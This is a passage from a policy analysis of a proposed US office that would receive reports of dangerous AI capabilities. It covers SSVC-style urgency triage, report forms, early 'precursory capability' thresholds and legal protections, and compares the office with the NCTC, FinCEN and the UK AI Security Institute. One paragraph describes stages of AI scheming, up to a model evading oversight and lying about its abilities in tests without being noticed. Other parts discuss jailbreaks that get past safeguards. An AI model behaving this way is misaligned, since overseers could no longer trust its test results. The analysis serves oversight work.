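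A second alarm at a fixed score would solve part of this problem with little extra effort. If the office also had to act whenever a model reached 50%, the fifth new release would trigger the alarm. But officials would have to know in advance which score was dangerous, and a fixed score on one test would miss several moderate abilities that are dangerous only in combination. It would also miss improvements between releases unless someone repeated the test. Continuous monitoring can deal with these cases, but it requires more staff and closer access to developers.

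The experts' objection is therefore only a weak argument against starting with a fire alarm, though it is a good reason not to rely on one for long. The IAPS researchers accepted this and used the objection to argue for permanent working groups, since many gradual changes would deserve attention without justifying a meeting of the National Security Council.

Their account of how the office would grow is less satisfactory. Congress and the president would decide whether to expand it once there was "more concrete evidence" that models had major implications for national security. The researchers do not say how much evidence would be enough, such as a number of reports, a test score or a length of backlog. Worse, an office that works like a fire alarm is poor at collecting evidence of gradual change. If it were too small to notice what was happening, it would raise no alarms, and politicians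 might take that as a reason to keep it small.

The founding law could have included measurable triggers for adding staff. One could release money for more analysts when the average time available per report falls below 40 hours, which happens in the illustrative office when more than 400 reports arrive in a year. This would be easy to measure, but it would respond to the number of reports and not to their seriousness. A second trigger could apply when a lead agency finds that a model's ability worked against real systems, so that one grave report would be enough.

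The office would also need funding ready for more analysts. Spending the original 83 hours on each of 1,000 reports would take about 52 analysts, more than five times the starting number. If Congress had to approve each increase through the ordinary budget process, the new analysts might arrive more than a year after the reports did.

### Assumptions from 2024 that no longer hold

The memo's view that models posed no immediate concern no longer holds for cyber abilities. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems within 30 days (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported on 1 December that leaders of four financial regulators had answered questions in Congress about their defences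 after a breach of a Treasury system. The memo's condition for enlarging the office has therefore been met in at least one of its six risk areas.

The government later set up a different arrangement. The 2026 order put the Treasury, which was not among the four candidates, in charge of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse collects and ranks software flaws, so it handles vulnerability reports more than reports about what a model can do. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using its provisions to create compulsory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, that decision depends on a model's cyber capabilities, so an exceptional ability to design pathogens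 would not by itself bring a model under the arrangement.

CISA's position has become less certain too. The order gives it a role in the clearinghouse, but it was not on the AI security task force that Trump announced in October, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. If an office were built around CISA's relationships with other agencies, the White House might no longer want to use those relationships.

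The nearest existing counterpart to the working groups is the TRAINS Taskforce, which studies the national security risks of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The taskforce mainly identifies and measures risks, whereas the groups in the 2024 plan would also have included companies and organised the response.

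The researchers' hopes for recruitment also look optimistic. They expected the office to attract specialists through flexible pay and direct hiring, which lets an agency skip some of the usual competition for federal jobs. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, finds that pay caps, slow hiring and rules requiring officials to sell investments still make the government uncompetitive with AI companies. Mahmood's proposals include a part-time reserve of technical staff. That might suit a coordinator whose workload could rise fivefold in a year, but companies would have to let their employees work part-time in a role that involves reading competitors' secrets.

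## A common report form and a rule for urgency

The 2024 plan for a fifteen-person office depended on a standard form for capability reports and a rule for deciding which reports were urgent, neither of which existed yet. The IAPS researchers wanted NIST, the federal standards institute, to lead the drafting, with help from AI companies and security specialists. They suggested adapting the methods of software security teams, who have sorted reports of flaws for decades.

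### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

They started from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a program's maker hears of a flaw before the public does. If the maker does not answer, or if the flaw affects several makers' products, the researcher who found it can turn to a go-between. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has accepted such reports since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Its staff work out whose products contain the flaw and agree on how long to keep it secret while the makers prepare a patch. The center normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists, so a company cannot suppress an embarrassing report. When the flaw is published, it gets a public identification number that lets users check whether it affects them.

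An AI capability cannot be patched, so the period of secrecy has no natural end. A coordinator could end it when defenders have finished the most urgent repairs or when a rival's model shows the same ability, whichever comes first.

### How SSVC ranks a software flaw

Security teams receive more reports than they can deal with at once, so they need a way to rank them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created one in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Decision Tree Model to Help Companies Prioritize Vulnerability Patching*. It is called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) and takes the form of a decision tree. In the version that CISA (2022) published for government agencies and infrastructure operators, an analyst answers four questions:

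1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The possible answers are "none", "public proof of concept" (a published method that attackers could copy) and "active".
2. Can an attacker automate the attack? The answer is yes only if software can reliably find the targets, prepare the attack, deliver it and break in. A single effective barrier, such as a required login, is enough for a no.
3. How much control does the attacker gain over the affected software? The answer is partial or total.
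4. How badly would an attack affect essential services and public well-being? The answer is high if at least one organisation's essential work depends directly on the software, or if the harm would be irreversible, such as several deaths. It is low only if both effects are minimal, and medium otherwise.

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means the flaw can wait for the normal update. "Track*" has the same timetable, but analysts watch more closely for changes. "Attend" brings in supervisors and calls for a fix sooner than usual. "Act" brings in the organisation's leaders and calls for a fix as soon as possible. Of the 36 possible combinations of answers, 18 lead to Track, four to Track*, ten to Attend and four to Act.

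The IAPS researchers preferred SSVC to the better-known Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity out of 10. They considered CVSS scores subjective and too narrowly technical, since a score may not reflect how many people use the affected product. Officials can also tell what to do next from an SSVC category, but not from a CVSS score of 8.1. SSVC still uses words like "high" that are open to interpretation. The researchers warned that one assessor might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand, so they wanted a version for AI to include rough orders of magnitude.

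### A leap found partway through training

Suppose a developer tests a half-trained model and finds that it can break into simulated power-station control systems without help, which its predecessor almost never managed. Nobody outside the company has used the model. An analyst applying CISA's tree would probably answer that there is no exploitation, the attack can be automated, the attacker gains total control and the public impact is high. The result is Attend. The table shows what happens if only one answer changes.

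| Changed answer | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | Attend |
| The attack cannot be automated | Track* |
| The attacker gains only partial control | Attend |
| The public impact is medium | Track |
| A public proof of concept exists | Attend |
| Attackers are already using the capability | Act |

All four combinations that lead to Act require active exploitation. This suits an agency that ranks software patches, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. But it is a poor fit for an office that is supposed to warn before the first attack, because no report could reach the top category until an attack had begun.

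The IAPS researchers suggested ease of exploitation and potential public impact as factors for an AI version, but they did not draw a tree. The question about exploitation could be replaced with one about whether attackers can use the ability now, will probably be able to within a year, or will need longer. The analyst would consider the planned release date, the security of the model's weights and the progress of rival developers. If the answer was "within a year" and the other answers were as serious as in the example, the decision would be Act.

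Two competent assessors could still disagree about the same test record. Suppose the model got stuck at a login page in one trial and a tester typed in a password. One assessor might count the login as an effective barrier, which would lower the result to Track*. The other might reply that a second common flaw would often get an attacker past the login, which CISA tells analysts to take into account. They might also disagree about whether the simulated machines resemble the ones that keep a power station running or only supporting equipment. If the machines resemble only supporting equipment, the public impact could be medium, and the result would be Track.

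CISA's decision tree has no "unknown" answer. Analysts have to make the most reasonable assumption from past events, and the agency acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence. There is little such evidence for a new AI ability. A version for AI capabilities could allow "unknown" and have it trigger a quick government test. The analyst would also need to go through the tree again as training continued, since the model would keep improving.

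A draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 offers one way to handle disagreement. It grades jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards. Assessors score a jailbreak on four factors: how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The scores produce a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A similar rule for capability reports would stop a developer from persuading reviewers to lower the level of a serious finding. It would also raise the average level, and an office with ten analysts cannot treat most of its reports as urgent.

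A capability office would need to apply Anthropic's first factor carefully. In the company's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A zero makes sense when judging one jailbreak, but if attackers already have tools as good as a newly reported model, defenders may be late, and a zero would hide that.

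### What belongs on the form

The IAPS study lists what a capability report should contain:

- the name and address of the developer, or of the evaluator if that is a separate organisation
- an identifier for the model, ideally in a standard format
- a marking that shows how sensitive the information is
- all evaluations of dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with their results, their extent and who took part
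- current and planned safeguards, including plans for responding to an incident
- the computing power and time used for training, the number and types of chips, how they were connected, where they were and who provided them

The researchers would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing system. The coordinator would also remove some details, such as testers' names, before passing a report to defenders.

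This list is better for identifying a model than for judging urgency, since it covers the chips in more detail than the test conditions. In the power-station example, the analyst would also need to know how closely the simulation matched real equipment, how much human help the model received, what each attempt cost and when the developer planned to release the model. The test set-up can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

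A form also needs a deadline. The IAPS researchers pointed to a 2022 US law that provides for infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. California, New York and the European Union have since set deadlines for some AI reports.

### Thresholds below the dangerous level

Defenders start late if a developer has to report only once its model is dangerous. Pistillo and Stix's *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (late 2024) found that companies usually disclosed capabilities at release or afterwards. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish its system card, which describes the model's safety tests, until 8 August.

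Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, propose earlier thresholds based on "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model must have before it can gain a more dangerous one. A burglar, for instance, must learn to hold tools before picking locks, and to pick locks before robbing a vault. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident. Pistillo and Stix arrange the skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

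Their example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the early zones, the model can reason about itself and understand that people have power over it. Later, it can work out that it would need to evade their oversight, and then lie about its abilities or goals in tests. Near the red line, it can do this under close supervision without anyone noticing.

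The power-station example could have zones too. A model might first write working attack code for a known flaw, then find new flaws, then combine several to get through a simulated network, and finally do the same against defended industrial equipment. A report at the second or third stage would give defenders more time than one at the fourth.

Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursory capability to government AI safety institutes when they first find it. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as a model approached the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would warn their counterparts abroad. The institutes could write their reports the way intelligence agencies write some secret ones, so that allies can receive the substance without the sources and methods.

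The proposal works only if the earlier skills are necessary for the later ones. A model might reach the dangerous ability by another route, or pass through several zones in a single training run. The earliest zones would also produce too many reports. Today's models routinely reason about themselves, so an office would learn nothing from a report of that ability. The middle zones look most useful, but they are hard to define. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes setting and testing thresholds for advanced cyber risks as challenging, although all the group's members have published frameworks that treat those risks as important.

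Evidence that cyber abilities improve steadily would strengthen the case for early thresholds. The Forum's executive director made that argument to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% in about a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93%. Meserole concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities should not have surprised anyone. But the forecast was about ordinary programming, not break-ins, and the Forum, which AI companies support, has some interest in presenting their models as unsurprising.

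### Protecting people who report

The IAPS researchers wanted Congress to model the legal protections on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lets companies share technical details of cyber threats with one another and the government. It protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, exempts such exchanges from antitrust law, keeps the material out of public records and preserves trade secrets. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

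The act would cover only part of what an early-monitoring office needs. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator covers a description of a particular attack method, but it might not cover a general finding that a model can break into power stations, and it does not cover a finding that a model can help design a pathogen. The act is also temporary. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a later extension ran until 30 September 2026. Protection after that date depends on another renewal, and companies can hardly base a permanent reporting channel on a law that Congress extends a few months at a time.

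Sharing information about AI capabilities raises harder antitrust questions than sharing information about ordinary cyber threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing cyber threat information would not normally break antitrust law. But test results for an unreleased model reveal far more about a company's business than a list of internet addresses used by hackers, because they show a good deal about its next product. In June 2026 Meserole was still asking for guidance on antitrust and export controls, and for clear rules on when the government might have to publish information that companies had supplied voluntarily.

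Fear of lawsuits can stop information even earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to leave warnings unacknowledged, because a written record of a danger could later help someone prove that the developer was negligent. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This does not show that liability was the reason, since an understaffed safety team might also fail to reply.

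Pistillo and Stix suggest several legal protections used in other fields. European money-laundering law shields people who report in good faith. The EU's cartel rules give full immunity from fines to the first company that supplies enough evidence, and the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Protection for good-faith reports looks like the best match. Cartel immunity works because each member fears that another will confess first, but a developer is often the only one that knows what its unreleased model can do.

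Outside researchers also need protection, as Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Trying to get dangerous answers from a model often breaks the developer's terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants must sign confidentiality agreements, which prevent them from sharing what they find with governments or other affected developers. A reporting law could override such agreements for reports to the coordinator. It would also have to protect employees from dismissal, which the 2015 act does not do.

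### Too many reports

Legal protection encourages people to report, and penalties for not reporting can lead them to report too much. The non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of online child sexual abuse. American platforms can be fined for knowingly failing to report it, but they face no comparable penalty for sending reports of little use. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and the center classed about 64,000 of them, roughly one in 570, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

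Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford University found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports to investigate first, partly because many lacked important information. For example, if a platform does not state on the form whether an employee has looked at a file, police may need a warrant to open it, which can delay the investigation.

An office that expects at most 1,000 reports a year will not face anything like this volume, but its reporters could have the same incentives. If companies can be punished for not reporting and the law defines dual-use capabilities vaguely, a cautious company will send in every test result. The IAPS researchers wanted precise definitions and clear publicity that the channel was for a small class of serious findings. They also suggested giving known companies and experts an electronic signature that would move their reports to the front of the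 queue. This would save time, but companies have reasons to play down their own findings, and an unknown researcher might send the year's most alarming report. The office could check for such mistakes by reading a random sample of low-priority reports in full.

### Shared standards in 2026

The most developed common form is FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI products. Its design draws on a comparison of 12 existing reporting systems and consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026). The form classifies a problem early and then asks only the questions that apply to it. It produces a machine-readable report that the sender can pass to several developers and coordinators at once. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the system at its 1 July launch as a demonstration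 that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes work to connect it to the CERT Coordination Center's disclosure process. FLARE-AI is for flaws in systems already in use, so an early-monitoring office would have to adapt it for models still in training.

Other efforts address related problems. In August 2026 an industry alliance proposed a confidential channel for security incidents and near misses involving AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Anthropic's scale comes closest to a shared rule for urgency. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped develop it, but it is a draft and grades only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

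The Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of the most advanced models. Meserole wants the government to strengthen channels like this one and the companies' existing contacts with the US centre, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. That is a good reason to start with them. But sharing is voluntary, and developers such as SpaceXAI are not members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that found a leap in hacking ability would tell its competitors.

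NIST has provided less than was hoped for in the 2024 plan. Its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models recommend that developers share the results of pre-release tests, but Pistillo and Stix found that the guidelines did not specify when. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging the US government to set up a central process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, judging their severity and deciding how to respond. It also wanted the US centre and the National Security Agency to meet monthly with developers about how well safeguards were holding up against attacks.

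## How older warning offices grew: counterterrorism and financial crime

The 2024 plan for a fifteen-person reporting office left open how the office would grow. Two American clearinghouses offer some evidence. One combines intelligence about terrorism, and the other collects banks' reports of suspicious payments. Each takes in warnings from many sources and passes them to agencies that can act, as a coordinator of capability reports would. Officials created both by executive decision, and Congress later put both into law.

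### The National Counterterrorism Center

In January 2003, President George W. Bush told the FBI, the CIA and the defence and homeland security departments to form a Terrorist Threat Integration Center. A congressional inquiry had found that intelligence agencies failed to combine what they separately knew before the attacks of September 2001. The centre opened on 1 May, 93 days after Bush announced it. It had about three dozen staff, all on loan from other agencies, according to *History* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which later became the centre's parent body.

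The quick start left the centre in an odd legal position. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* explains that the centre had no statutory mandate, and that Congress had given much the same job to the new Department of Homeland Security a few months earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Question New Intelligence Center's Role* reported that House members asked the centre's director, John Brennan, why the department could not do the work itself. He called the centre an "innovative joint venture" and stressed its access to other agencies' information.

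By February 2004 Brennan oversaw more than 100 analysts, according to Government Executive's *John O. Brennan* (2004). That July, the commission investigating the 2001 attacks recommended building on the existing centre to create a National Counterterrorism Center that would also plan the government's response to terrorism. Bush created it by executive order on 27 August. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) described the new powers as interim, and 112 days after the order Bush signed a law to replace them. The centre had more than 300 staff by March 2005, according to Masse's *The National Counterterrorism Center* (2005). It had more than 500 by 2011, and ODNI later counted over 1,000, including contractors. The centre's budget is not public, but the Congressional Research Service called it relatively small in 2011 and said most of it paid for staff.

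The law added several things that Bush could not have provided alone. Under the order, the Director of Central Intelligence appointed the centre's head and controlled its work, whereas the law has the president nominate the head and the Senate confirm the choice. Masse notes that some people expected this to make the centre's analysis more independent, though a presidential appointee might also feel bound to promote the administration's policies.

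Congress also gave the Director of National Intelligence the power to settle disputes between the counterterrorism centre and other agencies. An agency head who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the president. The 2024 plan for AI reports has no such rule for ordinary cases. The counterterrorism centre can assign tasks to agencies, but it may not direct the operations that follow.

The centre carried on under its statute after a 2008 executive order revoked the 2004 one, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center*. But a statute does not fix an office's size. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence planned to cut ODNI's staff of nearly 1,850 by almost half, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. More firings began in July 2026, and SAN's *Trump's new intelligence chief starts purge of agency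 workforce* reported that the counterterrorism centre would probably be among the hardest hit. Two anonymous sources confirmed the cuts to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the government had published no details.

### The attempted bombing of December 2009

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. The National Counterterrorism Center had by then existed in law for five years and had access to all the intelligence agencies' databases. A White House review, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, concluded that agencies had shared their information adequately but that analysts at the CIA and the centre had not put it together. Staff who maintained the list of suspected terrorists had not searched every available database. One finished intelligence report went out late, and the government had no process for tracking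 responses to reports.

The Senate Intelligence Committee was harsher, finding in May 2010 that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking all terrorist threats and that the centre was not adequately organised or resourced for the job. Two senators added that the centre's staff saw their main task as writing high-level assessments for senior officials. In a later overview, the centre (NCTC) put more of the blame on other agencies, several of which had not passed on identifying details for the watchlist. Both accounts may be right, since a detail can be in a searchable database without anyone sending it to the people who need it.

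The centre responded by creating a Pursuit Group to follow up leads and a separate directorate for terrorist identities. An AI office would need the same kind of follow-up from its first day, because passing a report to six agencies without assigning anyone to check on it would repeat the mistake of 2009. Follow-up would be fairly easy at the office's expected size. If ten analysts divided 192 reports a year, each would have about 19 to follow until a defender had acted or decided that no action was necessary.

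### FinCEN's slow start

No disaster prompted the creation of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and it took much longer to set up. The US Customs Service proposed such an office in December 1981 because agencies were investigating money laundering separately and coordinating poorly, but nobody acted on the idea. Two studies in 1987 found similar problems, and a presidential drug strategy in 1989 called for better coordination. The Treasury Secretary created FinCEN by departmental order on 25 April 1990. This history comes from *Money Laundering* (1991), an early review by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress.

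By December 1990, FinCEN had filled 149 of its 196 authorised posts. Its budget request for the 1991 fiscal year was $16.2 million. It gained access to data more slowly. FinCEN negotiated with other agencies one at a time, and after eight months it had signed agreements with only two, Interpol and the Postal Inspection Service. Even so, it was soon useful. In one early case, its staff discovered that four separate investigations concerned the same international laundering operation, and they put the investigators in touch with one another.

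For the rest of the decade, FinCEN's duties grew while its staff stayed about the same size. In 1994 the Treasury gave it the job of writing anti-money-laundering rules and recommending penalties for banks that broke them. *Money Laundering* (Rabkin, 1998), a GAO testimony, reports that FinCEN had 156 staff in 1992 and 162 in 1997, with a budget of about $24 million for 1998. It was producing fewer analyses and had missed all three deadlines that Congress set in a 1994 law. Penalty cases took an average of three years in 1992–1997, up from less than two in 1985–1991, although some of that delay dated from before FinCEN took over the work.

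FinCEN's managers coped by letting other agencies do more of the searching. Federal investigators visited FinCEN to use its databases, and state police gained online access to banks' reports. The managers also turned away requests that did not directly support law enforcement, such as background checks for job applicants. Over 90% of the federal officials who answered GAO's survey found FinCEN's help with particular cases useful. According to Government Executive's *Following the Money* (2000), the office still had only 168 employees in October 2000.

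### What Congress added after September 2001

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks. The act made FinCEN, which the Treasury had established by order in 1990, a bureau of the department (U.S. Code, *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*). It also wrote FinCEN's main duties into law, including the government-wide data service that the 1990 order had described.

The act's powers over private companies were a bigger change. Investigators can now send suspects' names through FinCEN to thousands of banks and ask whether they hold matching accounts. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 1,065 such requests, which covered 6,883 suspects and produced 64,259 positive responses. Banks can also register to share suspicions with one another, with protection against lawsuits that a Treasury order could not have granted. AI developers would need similar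 protection from Congress before they compared test results with rivals.

FinCEN's later growth was mainly in its budget. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* shows that appropriations rose by half, from $127.0 million in fiscal year 2021 to $190.2 million in 2022, while staff rose only from 271 to 286. By 2025 FinCEN had the equivalent of 259 full-time staff, about a third more than the posts authorised in 1990, and its budget was roughly five times the original after inflation. It spent more on services from outside the government than on its own employees. For 2027 the president requested $210.2 million and 42 more posts.

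### Millions of reports and few readers

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The suspicious activity reports alone amount to about 18,500 for each member of FinCEN's staff. The staff cannot read every report, so they run a database that 464 agencies can search. They produced only about 540 analytical reports of their own that year.

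This arrangement works better for investigating a known suspect than for discovering a new one. Of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened in 2025, 88.6% had a filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with a filing. BuzzFeed News, drawing on a large leak of suspicious activity reports, reported in 2020 that most were never read, according to its sources. An unread report can still help a detective who searches for the right name five years later, but a report on an AI capability would be too late by then, because attackers would have had the capability for most of that time.

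The Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in 1972 and has not updated it. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's portal, though this understates their use somewhat because some agencies also search copies on their own systems. A fixed computing threshold for AI models would have a similar problem as chips became cheaper.

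FinCEN has also struggled to find out what its reports achieve. In 1990 researchers at Harvard's Kennedy School advised it to measure its effect on other agencies' work, such as arrests or changes in tactics, because counting inquiries would show only how busy it was. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO found in 2022 that FinCEN still received limited data from law enforcement agencies about how they used the reports. An AI office could avoid this problem by asking every defender, a month after each report, what they had done differently because of it, which would take little work with a few hundred reports a year.

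### Staff on loan

Both offices depended heavily on staff from other agencies. FinCEN borrowed all 48 of its planned criminal investigators, for periods of one to three years. Customs and the Internal Revenue Service supplied 29 of the first 37. According to GAO, the investigators were meant to bring knowledge of different kinds of crime and of what their agencies needed from FinCEN, and to teach their colleagues how to use the new office when they returned.

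Borrowed staff also helped the counterterrorism centre get access to information. Bush's 2004 order specified that each agency's representative at the centre would normally keep working under that agency's legal authorities, so an FBI analyst could sit beside a CIA analyst without either agency giving up control of its powers. By 2011 the centre had brought more than 30 agency computer networks into one building.

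In a 2007 Army War College paper that the Congressional Research Service discusses, Colonel Brian Reinwald argued that the centre's borrowed staff stayed loyal to their home agencies and that the centre avoided conflict with those agencies. The centre relied less on borrowed staff as it grew. All its staff were on loan in May 2003, and about 60% were in 2011. Later, when it had more than 1,000 staff, about 40% represented other agencies.

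An AI office could start the same way. If nine of its fifteen staff came from agencies such as the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and the health department, it would have security-cleared specialists and a contact in most of the agencies that might have to respond. It would probably also open sooner, since those nine would already work for the government.

But an AI office would have to borrow staff from developers, not other agencies, to get anyone who had worked on a new model. The Treasury Department's *Establishment of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (1990) set a precedent by allowing FinCEN to take experts from private industry. An AI office would have to keep such staff from seeing reports by their employers' competitors, which would make up most of its files.

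### Growing before an attack

Congress wrote both offices into law because of an attack, but an AI office is supposed to grow before one happens. FinCEN's experience in the 1990s, before the attack, is discouraging. Everyone involved agreed that money laundering was a serious problem, and auditors documented missed deadlines and slow cases, but the number of staff barely changed.

Supporters of an early AI office can reply that a small office lets lawmakers expand quickly once they decide to. The commission investigating the 2001 attacks could recommend building on a working centre, whose staff then grew from about three dozen to more than 300 in under two years. Congress could make FinCEN a bureau in a single sentence because FinCEN already had staff, databases and eleven years of contacts with other agencies. Bills to put the US centre for AI testing into law would also build on an existing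 office.

The reply is persuasive about speed, since hiring and negotiating access to data both took months even when ministers and presidents were in a hurry. It is less persuasive about whether a warning office prevents disasters. Bush created the threat centre after the attacks, so FinCEN is the only example here of an office that already existed, and it did not prevent them. A rising score on an AI test also may not give politicians a reason to act, as an attack does.

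FinCEN's budget increase in 2022 is a more hopeful precedent because it came without an attack. A year earlier, Congress had passed a law that gave FinCEN specific new work, including keeping a register of the people who own American companies. A legislature may therefore be more willing to pay in advance for a defined task, such as running a compulsory reporting system, than for general readiness.

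Such a system would also change what the AI office received. Banks report because the law requires it, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025. AI developers often share information with the government by agreement, so an office that relied on these agreements would be more likely to fail to receive an important report than to receive too many trivial ones. Even a legal duty to report would probably not produce as many reports as FinCEN receives, because about 335,000 businesses file reports with FinCEN and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

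The ownership register also shows that a statutory basis provides limited protection. In March 2025 FinCEN issued a rule that exempted about 99% of the businesses that had been required to report their owners, although the law that created the register remained in force. GAO found that searches of the register by the six agencies in a pilot programme had already fallen sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low through March 2026. FinCEN attributed this to lawsuits and changes to the programme as well as its own rule.

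## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government that tests frontier models before and after their release. Unlike America's counterterrorism centre, which grew after an attack, it grew from almost nothing to more than a hundred technical staff without one. Ministers set it up by announcement rather than by act of Parliament, funded it, and changed its name three times in 22 months.

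### From taskforce to institute

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The £100 million was start-up money, on top of £900 million the government had already promised for computing. At first, the taskforce was supposed to both monitor danger and help Britain build and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

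Its purpose narrowed within five months. On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), called it "a start-up inside government" whose mission was to build a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The report argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". That November, around the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

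The last change came under a different party, when the Labour government renamed the office the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Dropping those topics was a small loss for an office that monitors dual-use capabilities. But the change needed only a ministerial announcement, so a later minister could narrow the work further in the same way.

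| Date | Name | Money | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million to start | One full-time frontier AI researcher |
| October 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | The same £100 million | Research team tripled |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Promise of level funding to 2030, subject to spending reviews | More than 30 |
| 2025/26 | AI Security Institute | £66 million for the year | More than 100 |
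| 2026/27 | AI Security Institute | £60 million planned, before an increase announced in October 2026 | More than 100 |

The early staffing figures come from the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In his second progress report, Hogarth (2023) counted 150 years of combined experience with frontier AI in a team that had barely existed that June. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* gives the figure for May 2024, and the institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff.

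The budget did not keep rising with the headcount. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated £66 million for 2025/26 and later planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. This was a 9% cut before inflation, for a period in which the institute expected models to become much more capable. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million, equal to half of the £240 million planned for the four years. The announcement gave no timetable, but if the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the budget would rise to £100 million a year.

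Even £66 million is a large budget for a monitoring office. It is more than ten times the $8 million that Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted for their fifteen-person coordinator, and far more than the roughly $10 million that Congress allotted the US centre for 2024. The institute costs more than the American plan mainly because it runs its own tests, which require researchers and computing. Divided among 100 technical staff, its budget is about £660,000 each, though it also covers administrators and grants to outside researchers.

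### Why it could grow quickly

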